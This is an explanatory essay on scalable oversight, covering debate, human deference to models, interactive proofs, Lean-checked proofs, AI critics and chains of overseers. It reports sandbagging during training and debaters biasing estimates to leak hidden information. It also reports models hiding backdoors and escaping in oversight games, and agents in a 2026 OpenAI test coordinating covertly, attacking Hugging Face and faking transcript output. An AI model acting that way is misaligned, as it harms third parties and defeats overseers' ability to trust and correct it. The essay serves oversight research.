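Even the corrected theorem uses human judgement of the smallest claims as the standard of truth, so it can't show that those judgements are right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers would need besides debate: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration (roughly, that the models try enough strategies during training to find the good ones). A model that was holding back, like the one in Ryd and colleagues' experiment, would violate the last condition.

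### Debate against consultancy

Researchers have run experiments to find out how real judges behave. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the consultant defended an assigned answer that was correct half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models of different strengths as consultants and found that judges agreed more often with the stronger ones. Because the consultants were often defending the wrong answer, this made the judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results of this early research as "some positive signs" for debate.

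However, this kind of consultancy is a low standard to beat. A judge who always believes a consultant whose answer was assigned will be right 50% of the time. The reporter in the refund example chose its own answer, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too. A debate that produced 70% accuracy would beat the consultancy but still be worse than simply believing the reporter.

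Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that open consultancy was hard to beat reliably in both Kenton's experiments and their own. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Arnesen and colleagues tested "double consultancy", where the judge hears a separate argument for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. This was the strongest alternative to debate in that experiment, which suggests that some of the benefit of debate may come simply from hearing a case for the other side.

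### People who would have done better by deferring

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could improve on a model that they knew was usually right. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

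Participants first gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked and could change their minds. The researchers taught them strategies that had seemed to work in earlier research, such as asking for specific facts and presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question. Half the participants also read an argument from the model for each answer before they began.

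| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before questioning the model | 55% |
| Participants who questioned the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read both arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The participants who didn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who did read them weren't significantly worse than the model, but they weren't better. Half of the participants knew they might receive a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this made no significant difference.

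The model's original answer was wrong for one question per participant, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, which means they introduced more errors than they removed.

That doesn't always make deference the better policy, because some errors matter more than others. If accepting a wrong answer had been more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one, following the participants' judgements would have been better than following the model's. This would often be true of refund software, because a bad release usually costs far more than a delayed one. The overseer should still compare relying on her own judgements with stopping every release for a specialist to check.

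The 72 corrections also varied in quality. In 20, the model dropped its original answer and argued for the right one. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several of its replies, or both. Those 40 show real oversight by people who knew very little about the subject, but they make up only about a fifth of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong.

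When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. But the arguments also made participants less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general, and there was no clear evidence that they helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who had read the arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities (an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better).

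So the arguments may mainly have made people more sceptical. This would help an overseer whose reporter was often wrong. But if the reporter were right 99% of the time, most of the reports she rejected out of scepticism would be correct, unless the assessor's arguments were much weaker when the report was right.

A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, similarly found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than the people, but that they did better than either alone where the people were better. The overall disadvantage of combining them disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, so the pattern may depend on the technology or on how people used it.

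### Research that makes people more confident

The participants in that experiment couldn't consult anything except the model. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers much more time and let them use the internet. Over several weeks, each person considered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject, reading a long answer by GPT-4 to each and researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received questions from GPT-4. The answers to these questions should have helped them find out whether GPT-4's argument was correct.

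The extra guidance produced no overall advantage, although the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of four more correct answers out of 48. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Two biases could contribute to this. Automation bias is a tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is a more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who believes her reporter is usually right could suffer from both. If she searches the documentation for "in-memory test database", she will find pages explaining that such databases are very fast, and may feel more certain that the two-millisecond test was fine. She would have learned more by looking for evidence that this build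 didn't use an in-memory database.

It isn't irrational to become more confident after finding support for an answer, and the research may have helped when the answer was right. But careful work didn't prevent mistakes here, just as it hadn't for Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Knowing about this effect would have given the freelancers a reason to discount their added confidence.

The overseer can reduce the risk by writing down her own estimate before she reads the report. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that mentions a similar measure, delaying when people see the AI's answer. Writing an estimate first will help only if she can form some opinion from the logs on her own. If she can't, someone other than the reporter could choose what she looks up.

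### What the judges already knew

Some earlier results were more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people answered hard questions more accurately when they could talk to a language model than either they or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of this research, reexamined the transcripts. On questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none, and each further message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. These results suggest that cross-examination was not responsible for the gains on these questions, because if it had been, people who asked more should have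 done better.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model when they couldn't. This strategy could score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, so she gets 70 right on average. The model gets 75 right, including 47 of the 60 she doesn't know. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the others, she gets 87 right without detecting any mistake in the model's reasoning. If a better model got 99 right, her knowledge could correct at most one answer.

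Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless. The pattern didn't appear in the other half of the data, which used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Nobody could answer those from general knowledge, so general knowledge doesn't explain any gains there.

An overseer who knows that the bank has changed its refund numbers can make better decisions today, but that knowledge doesn't give her a way to check claims she knows nothing about. A company that measures how well its overseers do with an AI system should therefore test them on faults they couldn't have recognised on their own, and compare the results with those of accepting every report.

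Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and show little about scalable oversight in general. Neither study had two systems answer each other over several rounds. Participants who read both arguments were told that the double-payment test passed and that it was too fast, but nobody pointed them to the settings file.

### A correct verdict and other beliefs

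Debate works only if true arguments have an advantage in persuading the judge. Khan and colleagues' experiments with consultants suggest that more capable models are more persuasive whichever side they take. In a debate, a more skilled opponent might offset this, but a persuasive debater can also influence what the judge believes about matters the two sides don't dispute.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this possibility in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They start from the fact that a debater can usually win in many ways, since it can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. It can therefore use these choices to pursue a second aim without losing the debate or saying anything the judge would reject.

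Suppose the release is safe, and the reporter proves it with 30 examples of refunds, all of which happen to involve customers who abused the refund policy. The overseer correctly concludes that nobody will be paid twice, but she may also come to believe that most refunds are fraudulent. Holland and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2026), who illustrate how language models can manipulate people's beliefs through their use of evidence, without making directly false claims.

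Their own result is mathematical and concerns the information a debater can reveal, rather than mistaken beliefs. They analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater estimates the probability of each step in a long computation and the other can challenge any estimate. The judge overrules an estimate only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. This margin is 1/600 in the strictest case if small errors in the steps don't grow. The debater can therefore shift its estimates slightly up or down according to some unrelated fact and still win. Each round reveals very little about that fact, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Doubling the bias roughly quadruples the information revealed, until the fact is fully revealed.

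Holland and colleagues propose having the opposing debater look for persistent bias across several rounds as well as within each one. This narrows the range of biases that can go unpunished, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the debate reveals nothing else.

Their paper shows why an overseer can be justified in believing a debate's verdict without being justified in believing everything else the debate made her think. She could trust the verdict because an opponent would have challenged a false claim about the release. No opponent had a reason to challenge the impression that refunds are mostly fraudulent, so if that matters, she should look at a random sample of refunds. The paper doesn't show that judges in a real debate would be misled.

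### Yudkowsky and Irving

Researchers disagree about whether work like this can succeed in time. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written pessimistically about the dangers of AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them can achieve "superalignment", which means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to do what people intend. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

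The research on debate supports both. In Yudkowsky's favour, debate needs several things to go right together. Hilton and colleagues list four, including debate itself, and if each had an independent 80% chance of working, the chance of all four working would be only 41%. Experts wrote the proof of the most promising protocol, and it still needed correcting. The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments couldn't improve on a model that was wrong a quarter of the time. An institution that made mistakes like these with a system much more capable than its staff might not get a chance to correct them.

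In Irving's favour, researchers have made the problem much more precise. They noticed obfuscated arguments in experiments, described what caused them, and within a few years developed a protocol that deals with them under stated conditions. Other researchers found the error in its proof. If the protocol's conditions fail, it should reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones, and the prover's average reward should fall below a known threshold. Developers could then see that training hadn't worked, which makes the protocol useful even to an institution that makes mistakes.

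Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he thinks only that AI companies' plans for alignment might work, and that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects the difficulty to change once models surpass human intelligence, because people will no longer be able to tell whether a model's work is good, and models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Researchers could test part of the case for debate now by giving debaters programs with faults that neither side can locate, and checking whether dishonest provers get as little reward as the theorem predicts. If they got more, that would count against Irving's optimism. Yudkowsky could accept a result that matched the prediction and still doubt that it would hold for systems far more capable than the people who judge their smallest claims.

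## Which reports can be verified by someone who could not have produced them?

Debate protects the overseer only if the assessor can find the reporter's mistakes. But the overseer can check some reports without the assessor's help, even though she could never have produced them.

Suppose the company's accounts are $8,412.37 short, and the reporter says that six of last month's 200 refunds add up to exactly that amount. There are about 82 billion ways to choose six refunds from 200, too many for the overseer to search by hand. But once the reporter lists the six, the overseer can add them up in a minute, without knowing how the reporter found them or whether it is honest.

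She has verified only the sum. Thousands of other sets of six refunds probably add up to the same amount, so the match is weak evidence that these refunds caused the shortfall. If the report claims that they did, she has checked only a small part of it.

She would have more trouble checking a claim that no six refunds add up to $8,412.37, because the reporter would have no short list to show her. Many safety claims have this form, such as "no combination of requests can cause a double refund." In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and other computer scientists developed interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests a claim by questioning a powerful prover.

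### A test that a liar can't pass

A well-known interactive proof concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are "isomorphic" if relabelling the points of one can make it identical to the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they aren't is harder, because a graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10^64 relabellings to rule out.

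Suppose an AI system claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The overseer can test the claim as follows:

1. She secretly picks one of the graphs by tossing a coin.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she picked.
4. She compares the answer with her coin toss, then starts again with a new toss and a new relabelling.

If the graphs really are different, the relabelled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, she could have produced the same copy from either graph with equal probability, so the copy contains no information about her coin toss. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. (You could test a friend who claims to taste the difference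 between two wines in the same way, even if they taste identical to you.)

This argument doesn't depend on the prover being honest. The overseer needs to believe that her coin was fair, that the prover couldn't see it, and that she relabelled the graphs correctly. She is in a good position to judge these things, though she could be wrong. If the prover could read the file where she recorded her coin tosses, 20 correct answers would prove nothing.

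Suppose a more capable assessor examines the graphs and says they are isomorphic. In the refund dispute, the assessor's verdict weakened the overseer's trust because the assessor was better at reading the logs she had relied on. Here she hasn't relied on her own reading of the graphs. To weaken her trust, the assessor would have to show a fault in the procedure, such as the prover knowing the coin tosses, or produce a relabelling that turns one graph into the other, which she could check point by point.

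If the assessor does neither, its opinion should make little difference. Suppose the overseer starts out 50% confident in the prover's claim. After 20 correct answers, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. Disagreement from an assessor that is right 95% of the time lowers those odds by a factor of 19, to about 55,000 to one. An unnoticed fault in the procedure is much more likely than 20 lucky guesses. But even if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prover could see the coin tosses, the odds after the disagreement would be about 53 to one, and the overseer could still be 98% confident. By contrast, an equally accurate assessor reduced her confidence in the refund report to 32%.

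### When the verifier makes mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what happens when the verifier is a person questioning a language model. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", meaning the person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or supporting steps, without knowing how the model arrived at it.

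The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout the review. Zhang and colleagues also need three numbers for each check:

- q, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly;
- c, the lowest probability that she does it correctly;
- a, the lowest probability that an honest model gives her an adequate answer.

The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most:

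p = 1 − c(1 − q)

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p each time the claim passes a check. She rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it once her score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate she will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers to her questions. If the claim is true, the model is honest, and she has time for enough checks, the probability that she accepts the claim is at least the product of a × c over all the checks.

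In one of their examples, a model claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices, which are grids of numbers. If one of the 400 numbers in its answer is wrong, checking a single number at random has only a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. Rusins Freivalds published a better method in 1977. The person tosses a coin for each column of the answer to decide whether to include it, then adds up the chosen columns. She adds up the same columns of the second matrix, multiplies the first matrix by that sum, and checks whether the result equals the sum from the answer. A wrong answer fails this test at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

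If she tolerates a 5% error rate and never makes mistakes, five passes are enough. If she does 99% of checks correctly, five are still enough, and she will accept a correct answer at least 95% of the time, assuming that the model always responds adequately. If she does only 90% correctly, she needs six passes, and that minimum falls to 53%. Extra checks protect her against false claims but also give her more chances to reject a true one.

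She may also want to choose questions in response to the model's answers, but those answers could lead her away from the error. Zhang and colleagues address this by fixing, before each round, the probability that the next question will be a random one with a known chance of exposing an error. When the question isn't random, she asks whatever she likes. The model sees the question but not how she chose it, so it can't be careful only with the random ones. The calculation assumes that her own questions catch no errors. If half of her questions about the matrices were random and she did 99% of the checks correctly, she would need 11 passes instead of five.

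The method works well for graphs and matrices because any false claim fails about half of the possible checks. It works much less well when a false claim fails only a few. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and a random check may have only a 1 in 100 chance of finding a conflict. A person who did 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to reach the 5% target, so checking all 100 requirements once would be better. The overseer's release is even harder to check, since a fault might appear for only one combination of requests in thousands. Zhang and colleagues say that claims about how a program behaves on every input may fall outside their guarantees.

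Questioning a model helps little if the verifier can't judge its replies, and nobody has measured how reliably people would carry out these checks. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the verifier in simulations, but that model didn't follow their rules for checking and accepting claims. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its correct ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones.

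### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or how many wrong proofs it tried first.

Lean lets a writer put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step or assume new axioms, so a reader should still check for both kinds of gap. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by one of its models. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry". According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release also lists the axioms used, and anyone can repeat the checks. To know what the code proves, a reader has to understand twelve formal statements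 and the definitions they use, instead of a 249-page manuscript.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose the reporter proves in Lean that the refund software never pays the same refund number twice. After the bank's change, a single refund might appear under two numbers, and the customer could receive the money twice without contradicting the theorem. The overseer needs a different theorem, that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid. She could notice this without understanding the proof, because it depends on what she knows about the business. Someone would also have to confirm that the formal description of the software matched the software the company was running.

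In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It described this as part of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. This is one critic's view, but if he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the code has no errors.

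### When the paper and the code differ

People also read the written version of a proof, and a Lean proof of the same theorem may not show that the written version is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. For x ≥ −1, it is true that:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

They wrote a bad proof of this, which claimed that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the code. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

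Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one place, the paper claims a bound that depends on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest results in the Lean code need five and are therefore weaker. In another, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

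A mathematician who has checked the formal statement can reasonably believe the theorem, but she shouldn't assume that Lean has verified every intermediate result in the paper. To use the four-derivative bound in her own work, she would have to check it separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing and so guarantee a faithful translation. An expert can still compare an individual paper with its code, but no program can make such comparisons correctly in every case.

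### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

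OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems.

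Lean would reject an argument that depended on a sign error, unless the translation corrected the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that Lean hadn't verified.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If it failed on 3,600 of them, and 2% of those failures produced a convincing wrong proof, there would be 72 wrong proofs. If nobody caught them, they could make up almost a fifth of the 372 groups. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model fails and how convincing its failures are,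 unless the proof is verified in Lean.

The release also produced a disagreement between AI systems. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model available to the public, about the manuscripts. Its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". She could dismiss this verdict if that result had a Lean proof and an expert had confirmed that the formal statement was right. Otherwise she would have only conflicting claims from two models, and would need somebody to check the proof.

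Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think validating the results could take years. A senior colleague of the same mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

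Poor writing doesn't weaken the justification for believing a theorem that Lean has verified, but it makes the proof much less useful to people who want to learn from it. It also prevents experts from checking results that Lean hasn't verified, which they might otherwise have been able to do.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Some researchers have tried to train models to write answers that are easier to check. Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games for this purpose in 2022. In these games, one model learns to give answers while a weaker model learns to judge them. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained provers to write both correct solutions to maths problems and wrong ones that would fool the verifier, so that the verifier would learn to recognise both. Zhang and colleagues report that this training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check.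 This is encouraging given that, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training for human approval made people worse at spotting errors. An important difference is that Kirchner's verifier learned from problems with known answers.

But a verifier that has learned from examples might still fail on an argument unlike any it has seen. Later research relies more on procedures with proven guarantees. Amit and colleagues (2025) train a model to convince a fixed program that its answers are correct, while the program questions it about each one. The program must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, including ones that nobody has trained yet. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let a program consult a person, and guarantee that it needs only a few of her judgements to catch a wrong claim. They treat her judgements as correct by definition, so their guarantee doesn't cover an overseer who misjudges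 the point she is asked about.

### Limiting how often an agent causes harm

An overseer who can't verify each report may still be able to limit how often an AI agent causes harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method based on conformal calibration, which adjusts a system's caution according to its recent errors. The agent scores several possible actions by how useful they seem. Weaker overseers, which can be AI models or simple tests, score the same actions and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of:

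usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for the cautious one)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. After each action, somebody records a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and λ changes by:

η × (loss − α)

Here α is the harm rate the company will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in 20 does harm. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the agent prefers the cautious alternative.

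The average loss is guaranteed not to exceed α in the long run, even if the situations the agent faces change or an adversary chooses them. In Overman and Bayati's experiments on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm closely matched the target. In the programming experiment, weaker overseers also restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm.

The method assumes that a safe enough alternative is always available and that somebody observes the losses. If nobody notices a double refund, the recorded loss is zero and the agent becomes less cautious. The method also fails to penalise an action if every overseer gives it the same score as the cautious alternative, which could easily happen when only the assessor would recognise the action's flaw.

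The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular action. If an agent handled 1,000 small refunds a day, a company might accept a known error rate and repay the customers affected. The same guarantee gives the overseer much less reason to approve a single release that could pay thousands of people twice.

### Research without an answer key

Much of what AI systems report comes with none of these kinds of checks. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on open research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but in both cases the researchers behind the original work rejected the agents' answers.

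Two cases can't show how often this happens, and the researchers who judged the answers could have been mistaken or attached to their own conclusions. But no program could have judged the answers for them. An overseer who received such a report could rerun the code to confirm the figures, and perhaps ask for Lean proofs of any theorems. She would still need someone's judgement on whether the experiment was a good test of the question and whether the results supported the agents' conclusion.

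## Can other AI systems do the assessing for the overseer?

The overseer could ask another AI system whether an experiment was a good test of its question, or whether a release is safe. An AI assessor usually costs less than a specialist and can read far more logs than any person. But if the overseer can't judge the assessor's work either, she has to trust a second system as well as the first.

### Dividing a question among assistants

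Christiano and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018, a method in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that each handle part of it. Overman and Bayati describe it as breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise. To judge a release, the overseer might ask one assistant which tests cover double payments, another whether those tests passed, and a third whether the tests contacted the database. Developers then train a new model on the answers she and her assistants reached together, so that it can answer such questions directly. Copies of that model become her assistants for harder questions, and the process repeats.

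She can check some of the small answers herself, at least in the first round, but she has to trust that the parts cover the whole question. She didn't know that a test's running time mattered, so she might never have asked whether the test contacted the database. An assistant could suggest that question, but unlike the assessor in a debate, it earns no reward for finding what the reporter left out. To be confident she had missed nothing, she would need something like Christiano's ascription universality, which requires the overseer and her assistants to know at least as much as the reporter.

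She also has to trust the answers she doesn't check, and a verdict that depends on many of them can easily be wrong even if each one is probably right. In later rounds the assistants have learned from earlier verdicts, so they may repeat any mistakes in them.

### When a critic finds nothing

An AI critic is a model that reads a report and lists its flaws. It makes the overseer's job easier because she doesn't have to think of the questions. As with a confession, an engineer can often confirm a flaw that the critic names. But if the critic finds nothing, the overseer has to trust that it would have noticed a flaw if there were one.

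How much the critic's approval is worth depends heavily on how many of the reporter's mistakes it misses. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reports are right, and that the critic wrongly disputes 5% of those, so it agrees with 855. If it misses 5% of the 100 wrong reports, it agrees with 5 of them, and the probability that a report it accepts is right is:

855 / (855 + 5) ≈ 99%

If it misses 60% of the wrong reports, the probability is:

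855 / (855 + 60) ≈ 93%

The overseer was 90% confident before she asked. The critic's agreement removes nearly all of her remaining doubt in the first case, but only about a third of it in the second.

A capable critic could miss 60% of the reporter's mistakes if the two systems have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same questions. For example, both might have learned from public code in which most tests use an in-memory copy of the database, and so might assume that a two-millisecond test is normal.

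### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual categories of question. Its measure of similarity allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different network design didn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

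Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder for people to find. If those mistakes also keep becoming more similar across models, the overseeing models will be more likely to share them. The study's results come from models that are now old, so an overseer would want to measure how often her own reporter and assessor make the same mistakes.

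The overseer can't work out from an assessor's overall accuracy how likely the reports it accepts are to be correct. Suppose 90% of reports are correct. One assessor wrongly disputes 2% of the correct reports and misses 60% of the wrong ones, while another wrongly disputes 10% and misses 10%. The first is more accurate overall (92% against 90%) because most reports are correct. But a report has a 94% chance of being correct if the first assessor accepts it, and a 99% chance if the second does. The second is therefore more useful to the overseer, as long as someone can investigate its extra false alarms.

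The company could estimate the overlap by collecting releases that the reporter wrongly called safe, perhaps from the bank's records, and counting how many the assessor also approves. Planted faults are less useful here because they test the assessor's skill, and the reporter might have caught them too. Even the collection of real mistakes is incomplete, because it leaves out any that everyone missed.

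### Chains of overseers

Some researchers hope to keep the gap between overseer and reporter small by having a model that people trust oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. The human overseer has to judge only the first model herself, but she has to trust that every later step worked. If each step had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would fall below half after 14 steps.

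Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains might do. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They then gave each model a rating for each role using Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Two players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time, and a player with a 400-point advantage wins ten games in eleven:

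probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

They also measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The estimates below are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, with the best number of steps between them.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
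|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

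Which role benefited more from general ability depended on the task. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis didn't. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than weaker models' flaws.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that general ability helps both sides equally, and that checking is so much easier than hiding that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. With a trusted model halfway between them, the Guard in each step has a 400-point advantage and wins 91% of the time, so both steps succeed 83% of the time. But if equally capable players are evenly matched, a single step across the same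 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two smaller steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues also found that a chain helps with tasks that favour the overseer and makes things worse with tasks that don't.

Their percentages are rough because they fitted lines to the results of simple games, instructed the models to misbehave, and assumed that each step succeeds or fails independently. The last assumption may be too optimistic. Transformer suggests that models could pass their blind spots on to the models they help build, so an instruction to check work carefully might gradually become one to make work look carefully checked. Each model could then approve the next without noticing anything wrong.

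### A real investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and describes how far they had to rely on AI to reach them.

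The investigators had six days at OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nobody could read all of this in that time, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand. The investigators were in the overseer's position, and METR says that in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

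GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of assessor, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked some of the output recorded in their own transcripts. A later search found at least 96 successful cases, and METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output. All the cases found were small and obvious tests.

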